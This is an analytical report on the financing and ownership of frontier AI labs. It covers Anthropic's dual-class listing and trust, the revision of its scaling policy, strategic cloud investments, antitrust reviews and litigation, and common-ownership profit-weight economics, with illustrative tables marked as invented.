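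SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, a month before OpenAI's request, from firms including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which both already owned shares in OpenAI. Greenoaks, which led SSI's next round, later became a lead investor in Anthropic. SSI said when it started that its business model would shield its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It has disclosed very little about what its investors received, so outsiders cannot check whether the model does this.

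### What Anthropic's investors can vote on

Anthropic's investors have supplied more money than almost any group of private shareholders in history, but they have very little control over the company. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, who was Razavi according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four, although one of the Trust's seats was vacant.

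Loops complained that the contracts behind this arrangement were secret, including the agreement that governs the trust. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published several of them as attachments to its prospectus. Rijo reported that these included the investors' rights agreement and the trust agreement.

The listing also changed who can vote. Some weeks before filing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give its seven founders collective control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five classes of shares.

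| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
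| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share held by Anthropic's founders gives them the decisive vote on every director the trust does not choose. Investors have therefore lost the one seat they used to fill. Class A shareholders can normally decide a vote only if most of the founders fail to agree, because the founders' share then follows the split among Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

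Employees who join one of Anthropic's competitors lose their Class E shares, according to Rijo. This is also a kind of exclusivity, but it applies to votes and staff and doesn't affect where investors put their money.

In 2023, Anthropic said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It did not publish the threshold, and critics worried that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to affect such a vote. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors have lost influence here as well.

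None of this guarantees that the trust will put safety first. Mowshowitz thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He also found nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

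OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on votes alone. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. Investors had no vote on his dismissal, but a company that needs more funding has to listen to potential investors.

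### Did the need for capital weaken Anthropic's commitments?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contains voluntary commitments about safeguards as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew part of that promise. According to Cravath, it would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

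Anthropic argued that if one careful lab stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. He denied that Anthropic had given in to market incentives.

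The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a lab is under the greatest pressure to cut corners. The new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus eight months later and found the same attitude. In his reading, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that the company expects to fall behind unless it can use AI to build better AI.

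Investors may have influenced the decision without asking for anything. A lab that has promised to stop under certain conditions has to tell investors that their money might pay for idle computers. If it does stop, it has no new model to show them at the next funding round. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month it changed the policy, which makes a connection plausible. But there is no public evidence that any investor asked for the change, and the timing would be the same if the company's own explanation were true. Competition and the need for capital are also hard to separate, because a lab that falls behind will find it harder to raise money.

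Anthropic did accept a serious commercial risk that month over another safety question. The US Department of War wanted to use its models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

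So the need for capital had not made Anthropic give way on everything. But a lab that refuses a customer loses that customer's business, while a lab that pauses for a long time could lose its next model and, as a result, its next round of funding. Reliance on investors' money is therefore likely to put more strain on a promise to pause than on limits to how customers use a model. That strain has probably grown since February, because Anthropic has signed long contracts for computing power that it must pay for even if it doesn't use it.

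### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's share sale totaled $93.5 billion. Newspapers reported $81.3 billion on the first day of trading, before the banks running the sale used their option to buy 147 million more shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the total (Anthropic, 2026), and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. At the same time, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the public price of $83 in a private placement, a negotiated sale outside the stock market.

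Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at its first-day closing price of $97 a share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gave $1.5 trillion at the lower price of $83, apparently because that figure includes shares that may be issued later, for example when notes convert. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of those already issued, which implies about 13.3 billion issued shares, worth $1.1 trillion at $83.

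By the same count, the public bought about 8.5% of the company. Amazon and Google together own 28%, with no voting rights. The prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" and adds that cloud companies may put other customers first, including rival labs they have invested in.

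A lab that goes public loses most of its means of enforcing exclusivity. A private lab can keep a fund out of its next round, but Anthropic cannot stop a fund from buying its shares on Nasdaq. Its accounts are now public, so a threat to withhold financial reports has much less force. An investor who dislikes a condition can also sell once any agreed waiting period has passed.

Anthropic still has some influence over who gets new shares. A company and its banks decide how to divide an initial offering, and a buyer at $83 had gained 17% by the end of the first day. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that individual investors would get up to 20% of the shares, leaving at least 80% for institutions. A lab could in principle favour institutions that had not invested in its competitors. It could also attach conditions to a private placement, since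 it negotiates with each buyer. There is no sign that Anthropic did either.

The listing also brings in index funds, which weaken exclusivity and increase common ownership because they buy every company in a stock-market index in proportion to its size. Their managers cannot promise to avoid a competitor in the same index. A fund that tracks the largest American companies may soon own Anthropic alongside SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which develop AI models. Anthropic may enter the indexes quickly, because index providers had introduced new admission rules by the time SpaceX listed, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted.

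Axios also expected some investors to value Anthropic's shares at a discount, because a public benefit corporation must balance profit against its stated mission. The shares rose 17% on their first day, so there is little sign that this put many buyers off. The mission may still have lowered the price, but nobody knows what the same company would have fetched without it.

New labs may gain indirectly from the listing. At least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money on Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. If they sell, the endowments and foundations that invest in their funds will have a lot of cash to reinvest, and some of it could go to new labs. Firms that keep their shares will still have a reason not to fund a newcomer that could take business from Anthropic.

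### How to detect delay, dearer capital and missing labs

The funding record is strong evidence that OpenAI's request did not cut its rivals off from capital in general. It can't show whether those rivals would have raised the money sooner or at a better price without the request. Investor demand for AI companies grew so quickly after 2024 that a lab could have lost several backers to the request and still raised more than it had planned.

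It is hard to judge the price of capital from the rounds themselves. Anthropic sold between 5.7% and 7.9% of itself in each of its four private rounds, while Thinking Machines Lab sold about 17% and AMI Labs about 23% to raise far less. But ordinary start-ups often sell about a fifth of themselves in an early round, because investors take a greater risk on a company with no revenue. These percentages would look much the same if OpenAI had never made its request.

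A better test would compare investors who took part in OpenAI's October 2024 round with similar investors who wanted to join but received no shares. Both groups believed in OpenAI, but once the round had closed, only the investors who received shares had anything to lose by ignoring the request. The figures here are invented.

| Investors | Funded a company on the list in the year before | Funded one in the year after |
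|---|---|---|
| Took part in OpenAI's round | 20% | 30% |
| Wanted to join but got no shares | 20% | 45% |

The rate at which participants backed OpenAI's rivals rose by 10 percentage points after the request, as the top row shows. This doesn't mean the request failed, because investment in AI was rising everywhere and the other group's rate rose by 25 points. The 15-point difference is an estimate of how much the request lowered the participants' rate.

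OpenAI's round could have had the same effect by using up the participants' money. A researcher could check this by repeating the comparison for AI companies not on the list. If participants had fallen behind by 15 points on those companies too, the request would probably not be the cause. If they had fallen behind only on the listed companies, another explanation would be hard to find.

The comparison covers a small number of investors, so a few decisions could change the result. Firms that got no shares may also have avoided OpenAI's competitors in the hope of getting into the next round, which would hide part of the effect. The names of those firms are not public, though xAI's lawyers might obtain them from OpenAI if xAI's claim goes ahead.

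The most useful evidence of delay would be a lab's own fundraising records, showing how many weeks passed between the first investor meeting and the close of the round, how many firms offered to lead it, and the reasons others gave for declining. xAI could produce such records for its December 2024 round. If two potential lead investors had withdrawn in October because of OpenAI, that would be evidence of harm even though the round closed at $6 billion.

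Labs that never got started have no funding rounds to examine, so a study of them would have to begin with the people who might have founded them. A researcher could list everyone who left a senior technical job at a frontier lab in a given year, then find out who tried to raise money to train large models, who succeeded, and who settled for a cheaper project. The study could compare founders whose plans competed directly with OpenAI's to founders who wanted to build models for fields such as chemistry or robotics.

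Murati, LeCun and Sutskever would all count as successes in such a study. But they were among the most famous people in the field before they sought funding, so their experience is a poor guide to how a lesser-known founder who needs $1 billion would fare. If venture firms turned such founders away because of a conflict with OpenAI or Anthropic, the meeting notes may be the only record.

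## Cloud and chip companies that own parts of several labs

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google are strategic investors. Each owns shares in a lab and sells it computing power, while also developing its own AI models. Nvidia and Microsoft both backed OpenAI and then Anthropic.

### How a strategic stake works

The investor pays cash for preferred shares or lends the lab money through convertible notes. In a second contract, the lab promises to buy computing power from the investor for years, usually whether or not the lab uses it.

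Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab promises to spend $40 billion on the company's servers. The first $10 billion is the cloud company's own money coming back, so in effect the lab pays for those servers with shares. The other $30 billion has to come from customers or other investors. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a major customer.

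Critics call such deals circular, but the labs have promised to spend far more than these investors are giving them.

| Investor and lab | Investor's money | Lab's promised purchases | Money as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $25 billion (April 2026) | At least $110 billion by 2036 | 23% |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40 billion (April 2026) | At least $121 billion by 2033 | 33% |
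| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion (November 2025) | $30 billion | 17% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion (early 2026) | $138 billion, including $38 billion promised earlier | 36% |

Lichtenberg took Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google from its final prospectus. The Microsoft figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported OpenAI's commitment in its quarterly report for March.

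Cloud companies also resell the labs' models. A business can buy Anthropic's Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the arrangement gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Amazon can therefore see what many Claude customers pay while selling them its own Nova models.

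This business can be worth a great deal to the investor before it sells any of its shares in the lab. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it earned from Xbox.

### Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic admitted that this growth had made its service less reliable at peak hours. OpenAI had just written to its investors that its computing capacity gave it an edge over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

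In April Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The final prospectus put the commitment at no less than $110 billion, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage".

Amazon had already invested $8 billion through convertible notes. It now paid $5 billion for non-voting preferred shares and offered up to $20 billion more. According to Amazon's quarterly report, none of the $20 billion was available at first. It becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take it. Amazon's announcement described this money as "tied to certain commercial milestones", which suggests sales targets for Anthropic rather than delivery of capacity by Amazon. In return for the money, Amazon receives new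 convertible notes or, now that Anthropic has listed, common stock. The offer expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029.

Under these terms, Anthropic gets money at about the time it has to start paying for the new servers. The terms help less if Amazon falls behind, because Anthropic would have to pay another supplier without this money. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the figures in the published contract for how much capacity Amazon has to deliver for each billion dollars, so outsiders can't tell what they are.

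Amazon could also put up to $5 billion into Anthropic's later funding rounds, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. It seems to have done so within weeks. Anthropic's May round included $5 billion from Amazon, and by the end of July $15 billion of the $20 billion remained, according to AllMind. The May investment brought Amazon's total to $18 billion.

The oldest part of that investment has been by far the most profitable. Amazon can convert its notes from 2023 and 2024 at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $5.05, $1 billion of notes converts into 198 million shares, worth $16.4 billion at the listing price of $83. Amazon's shares in Anthropic, excluding the notes it still holds, were worth about $161 billion at that price, which is more than Anthropic's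 ten-year commitment to AWS.

Amazon said that its engineers talk with Anthropic's almost every day and that Anthropic's experience of training Claude shapes the design of Amazon's future Trainium chips. This gives Anthropic chips that suit its models.

### Who owns what

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated in March that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would together own about 46% of OpenAI once they had paid everything they promised. Anthropic's prospectus has since provided exact figures for its two largest shareholders. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, so its ownership figures are still partly estimates.

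| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% by its own count; about 23% by Siegler's | A little over 1%, plus the non-voting shares it bought at the listing |
| Amazon | 1.8% for the $15 billion it has paid; 5.9% if it pays $35 billion more | 14.6%, non-voting; 23.6% if it converts all its notes |
| Google | None disclosed | 13.4%, non-voting |
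| Nvidia | About 4% if it pays the full $30 billion | About 3%, partly non-voting |

The two figures for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI differ because Siegler accounted for the new shares OpenAI agreed to sell in its March 2026 round, which reduce every earlier holder's percentage. The Anthropic figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are rough calculations that start from Siegler's estimates of 1.3% and 2.6% and lower them to account for the shares Anthropic has issued since. Nvidia's figure also includes the $10 billion of non-voting shares it bought at the listing, about 0.9% of the company.

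Amazon and Google lose little money by having no votes at Anthropic. Their Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. A buyer therefore has no reason to demand a discount for the lack of votes.

Both companies also face limits on how much of Anthropic they can own. A contract caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Amazon can convert its notes only while its stake is at or below 12%. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon could have waived that limit for the listing but chose not to.

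Microsoft probably has more influence at OpenAI than Amazon or Google has at Anthropic. Microsoft accounts for its stake by the equity method, recording a share of OpenAI's profits and losses as its own. Accounting rules generally require this method when an investor has significant influence. Amazon does not use it for its shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. However, Microsoft's 27% stake does not let it choose OpenAI's board, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

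Amazon has an agreement to buy another $35 billion of OpenAI shares. It may buy them whenever it likes at the price it paid in early 2026, so it gains if OpenAI's value rises. It must buy them if OpenAI lists in the United States or meets certain milestones, even if the value has fallen. The agreement ends if neither has happened by the end of 2028. Amazon therefore already has a financial interest in OpenAI's success, though its $161 billion of Anthropic shares gives it a much greater interest in Anthropic's.

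Google and Nvidia have also invested in smaller labs. Reuters reported in April 2025 that both had backed Safe Superintelligence, and Nvidia also joined Thinking Machines Lab's first funding round. In 2015, Google and Fidelity together invested $1 billion in SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, so Google owns part of xAI if it still holds those shares.

### What the FTC staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without suing anyone. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic.

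The staff found that, besides shares, the cloud companies had rights to part of the labs' revenue, and some could expect the lab to consult them before important decisions. Some terms also restricted the labs' freedom to work with other cloud companies. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investors' services. According to the summary of the report in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government’s Plans for Google*, this could give the largest companies an unfair advantage in developing chips, building data centres and training models.

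Investors also received confidential information from the labs, including technical details and business results that other cloud companies could not see. An ordinary investor might learn a lab's budget, but a cloud company that helps train the lab's models can learn how they perform on different chips, which is useful to a company that makes both chips and models.

The staff also worried that labs would find it hard to switch suppliers. A lab may have to pay for contracted capacity it no longer wants, and its engineers may have to rewrite much of their software for another company's chips. Anthropic has reduced this risk by training on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and it sells Claude through the three largest clouds. A smaller lab may not have enough engineers to do the same.

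The staff described possible harms without measuring them and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the report came out, which made an early lawsuit less likely. According to Lichtenberg, Lina Khan, who opened the study as chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

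### Why the UK authority went no further

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships and decided it had no power to investigate any of them as a merger. It can do so only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must together supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK.

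In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for merger review, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold of the time and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

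The CMA took longer to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It asked for comments in December 2023, shortly after Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI, and reached a decision only in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. UK law treats a move from influence to control as a new merger, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained control. It concluded that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft's computing power. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

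None of the three decisions addresses whether a partnership harms competition. The reasoning on Amazon is also out of date, because the lab now has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue and almost certainly passes the UK turnover test. If the CMA reviewed the partnership again, it would have to decide whether a company with 14.6% of the shares and no voting rights can still influence a lab that relies on its chips.

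### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

The US government came closest to breaking one of these ties in its case against Google over internet search. In November 2024, the Justice Department and the states suing with it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, and to ban similar investments in future. Google had by then invested around $3 billion in Anthropic.

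Anthropic objected on 14 February 2025. According to PYMNTS, it told the court that ending the relationship "would harm both Anthropic and competition more generally" and would be a windfall for its larger competitors, including Google. It also feared a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money.

That fear was reasonable. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, a stake worth $8.6 billion at the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in that month's funding round. If Google had been looking for buyers at the same time, investors could have bought Google's existing shares instead of Anthropic's new ones, and Google, under a court order to sell, might have accepted a low price.

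On 7 March 2025 the Justice Department dropped the demand, saying a ban could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It instead asked that Google give notice before making new AI investments. The judge later refused to apply the notice requirement to small investments.

The Justice Department may have been right to worry about the effects of a sudden sale, but there were milder remedies. A court could give an investor several years to sell, or let it keep the shares but limit the confidential information it receives.

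### *Bryant v. Microsoft*

In *Bryant v. Microsoft*, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California in October 2025. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by the law firm Bathaee Dunne, they argued that Microsoft had used its supply contract with OpenAI to hold OpenAI back as a competitor.

The contract required OpenAI to run its products only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft was meanwhile developing Copilot, an assistant that competes with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs say Microsoft gave OpenAI too little computing power as demand for ChatGPT soared. They say OpenAI therefore charged developers more for each token, the small unit of text by which labs price their models, and subscribers got slower answers and waited longer for new features.

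The plaintiffs relied heavily on what happened to OpenAI's prices when Microsoft loosened the limit, calling it "a powerful natural experiment". In early 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek started a price war, but by the plaintiffs' count OpenAI's token prices stayed at 136 to 200 times those of competitors. In June Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy computing power from Google, and OpenAI's token prices fell by 80%.

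The 80% fall in token prices is weaker evidence of an overcharge for subscribers than for developers. The plaintiffs themselves say a subscription cost $20 a month in February 2023 and still cost about that in October 2025, so the fall did not lower subscribers' bills. To show an overcharge, subscribers would have to prove that $20 should have bought a better service. Token prices were also falling across the industry as models became more efficient, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with Microsoft.

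Microsoft also stood to gain from OpenAI's growth, because it earned money from OpenAI's use of Azure and owned a large share of the company. Withholding computing power from OpenAI would have made sense only if Microsoft gained more from Copilot than it lost in Azure revenue and the value of its stake. Microsoft may instead have been unable to build data centres fast enough.

In September 2026 the judge refused Microsoft's request to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Judging by the headline, other claims continue in court. Judges usually dismiss a claim this early because the plaintiffs have not alleged enough to support it, and nobody has yet tested the facts, so the ruling does not settle whether Microsoft deliberately limited OpenAI's supply.

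The plaintiffs had also asked the court to stop Microsoft from controlling OpenAI's supply in future. That request became much less important two weeks after they sued, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts as part of OpenAI's reorganisation. OpenAI promised at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and has since made its $138 billion of commitments to Amazon.

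### SpaceX as Anthropic's supplier

Anthropic now buys computing power from a direct competitor too. When it announced its May 2026 funding round, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with SpaceX to use chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. xAI built these data centres in and around Memphis to train its model, Grok, and SpaceX acquired them when it bought xAI. The announcement did not include a price.

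SpaceX had financial reasons to agree. Chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so leaving them idle wastes money. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a large customer would make its AI business more attractive to investors. The drawback was that the chips would help a competitor improve its models.

In the same weeks as the SpaceX deal, Anthropic also signed for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. If SpaceX were its only supplier, the arrangement would be dangerous for Anthropic, since SpaceX could raise the price or take the chips back whenever Grok needed them. A supplier that competes with a lab has much less power over it if the lab can buy computing power elsewhere. OpenAI could not do so during the years covered by *Bryant*.

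The SpaceX agreement also suggests that a lab can get computing power from a competitor without giving it an ownership stake, since neither company has disclosed one. A young lab might not be able to do the same, because Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue when it signed and SpaceX could be fairly sure that it would pay.

### More capital, or a choice of winners?

Strategic investors have added to the money available to leading labs. Before Anthropic went public, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion, together 29% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had raised. Google invested even though Anthropic competes with Gemini for many of the same business customers. Anthropic might have raised most of this money from others, at least in 2026, when investors were eager for its shares.

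It could not have replaced the computing power so easily. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as soon as it is ready, according to 鲍's Chinese account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If capacity is that scarce, the chips Amazon promises to one lab are unavailable to others. A new lab with $2 billion in the bank cannot reserve them with a $100 billion commitment, as a large established lab can.

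Amazon also has good reasons to support more than one lab. It earns money when customers run models on its servers, whoever made the models, and strong competition between labs keeps prices low and use high. Jassy said he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several. Google has less reason to want this competition because it makes a frontier model itself.

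The labs have some bargaining power too. AWS had $578 billion of unfilled orders at the end of September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised it about $248 billion, so they could account for as much as two-fifths of that total. Mistreating either lab would be very costly for Amazon.

The evidence therefore suggests that these cloud and chip companies affect established labs and newcomers differently. Anthropic and OpenAI can make several suppliers compete for their business, and strategic investors have made both labs stronger competitors. A newcomer has to persuade one of a few companies to reserve scarce chips for it. xAI came closest to doing without a cloud company by building its own data centres, but it still needed Nvidia's chips and took investment from Nvidia.

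If Amazon won't rent computing to a new AI lab, the lab can try Google or Microsoft, but all three own part of Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft also own part of OpenAI. The lab can also rent from smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, but most of them buy their chips from Nvidia, which owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

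## How shared owners could change a lab's decisions

Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When one of these labs wins a customer from the other, Amazon gains on one stake and loses on the other. Many funds also hold smaller stakes in both. If shared owners have any influence over a lab's managers, the managers may compete less hard than they would if their owners had backed only that lab.

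Economists describe the effect of shared owners with a **profit weight**, the value that managers put on a dollar of a rival's profit because their owners also own part of the rival. Managers ignore the rival's profit at a weight of zero and care about it as much as their own at a weight of one, as they would after a merger. The theory doesn't require any agreement between the labs, because each lab's managers act alone with their own shareholders in mind.

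### From owners' returns to a profit weight

*Financial transaction costs and industrial performance* (Rotemberg, 1984) proposes that managers maximise a weighted average of what their shareholders want, including shareholders who also own other companies. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) separates an owner's claim on profits from its control over decisions. In its model, each owner cares about the total return on everything it owns, and managers weight each owner's return by its control.

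Suppose a founder owns 40% of an invented Lab A, fund X owns 20% and company Y owns 10%. Small shareholders with no influence own the rest, so the calculation leaves them out. X also owns 10% of Lab B, and Y owns 15%. Assume for now that each owner's control of Lab A equals its share.

Lab A's managers are considering a price cut that would raise its profit by $100 million. The cut would cost Lab B $400 million, because Lab B would lose some customers and have to charge its remaining customers less.

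| Owner | Gain through Lab A | Loss through Lab B | Net result | Net result × control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder (40% of A) | $40 million | None | +$40 million | +$16 million |
| Fund X (20% of A, 10% of B) | $20 million | $40 million | −$20 million | −$4 million |
| Company Y (10% of A, 15% of B) | $10 million | $60 million | −$50 million | −$5 million |

X and Y would both prefer Lab A to keep its prices unchanged. But the last column totals +$7 million, so the managers cut prices.

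The profit weight comes from the same sum for a single dollar of profit at each lab. For a dollar at Lab A, the founder's control times its share is 0.16, X's is 0.04 and Y's is 0.01, a total of 0.21. For a dollar at Lab B, X contributes 0.02 (0.2 × 0.10) and Y contributes 0.015 (0.1 × 0.15), a total of 0.035. Lab A's managers therefore value a dollar of Lab B's profit at 0.035/0.21, or about 17 cents. For any two companies *j* and *k*, the formula is:

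*Profit weight of j on k = (sum over owners of control in j × share of k) ÷ (sum over owners of control in j × share of j)*

If Lab A values a dollar of Lab B's profit at one-sixth of a dollar of its own, it gives up a price cut only when the cut would cost Lab B more than six times what Lab A would earn from it.

Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 about a coefficient of "effective sympathy" between people. Economists still use such weights, for instance in *Characteristics Design* (2026), a theory of how companies differentiate their products.

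The result depends heavily on who controls Lab A.

| Who controls Lab A | Profit weight on Lab B |
|---|---|
| Founder, X and Y, in proportion to their shares | 0.035/0.21 = 0.17 |
| Founder alone, because X and Y hold only non-voting shares | 0 |
| X and Y, after the founder has sold out to many small shareholders | 0.035/0.05 = 0.70 |

X and Y own the same number of shares in all three cases. The weight is highest when the founder has gone, because nobody with influence then wants Lab A to win at Lab B's expense.

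Non-voting shares can still matter if their owner runs a competing lab. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and controls a competing model, Gemini, so it loses about 13 cents of share value for every dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Anthropic. Vives calls such a stake cross-ownership, since one company owns part of another. Google's weight on Anthropic's profit would be about 0.13. Anthropic's weight on Google's profit is zero on this theory, because Google has no votes at Anthropic.

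### The modified concentration index

Competition authorities often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent. A market split equally between two labs scores 5,000 (50² + 50²), and a monopoly scores 10,000. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed a modified index in 1986 for markets where companies own parts of each other, and economists later adapted it to common ownership. The modified index starts with the ordinary HHI. For each pair of companies, it adds the product of their market shares and the weight the first gives to the second's profit, then the same product with the weight the second gives to the first's.

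Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have half the market and a profit weight of one-sixth. Lab B would have about that weight if a founder with no stake in Lab A owned 42% of Lab B. Common ownership then adds about 833 points (2 × 1/6 × 50 × 50), for a modified index of 5,833. A full merger would add 5,000 points, so by this measure common ownership has one-sixth the effect of a merger.

Vives relates the index to prices when companies sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. The average margin, which is the share of the price above the cost of serving one more customer, equals the index (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand. If customers buy 2% less when the price rises by 1%, the elasticity is 2. The margin is then 25% without shared owners (0.5/2) and about 29% with them (0.583/2), so a service that costs $1 to supply would sell for $1.41 instead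 of $1.33.

A regulator could use the 833 points to pick out markets to examine more closely. The number does not show that any owner has influenced anyone, because the amount of control is an assumption. It also changes for reasons unrelated to ownership. If a better model raised Lab A's market share to 80%, the points from common ownership would fall to 533 (2 × 1/6 × 80 × 20), even if no investor had bought or sold stock. For this reason, Vives considers the index a poor way to test whether shared owners cause higher prices, and some later studies compare prices with the profit weights directly.

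The pricing model is also only a rough fit for AI. Labs reserve computing capacity long before they sell it, which resembles choosing how much to produce. But their products are not identical, and a programmer who prefers Claude may not switch to ChatGPT for a slightly lower price.

### How owners could influence managers

The profit weight is based on the assumption that managers consider their owners' other investments. Shareholders can make them do so in several ways, some of which work much better at an ordinary listed company than at a frontier lab.

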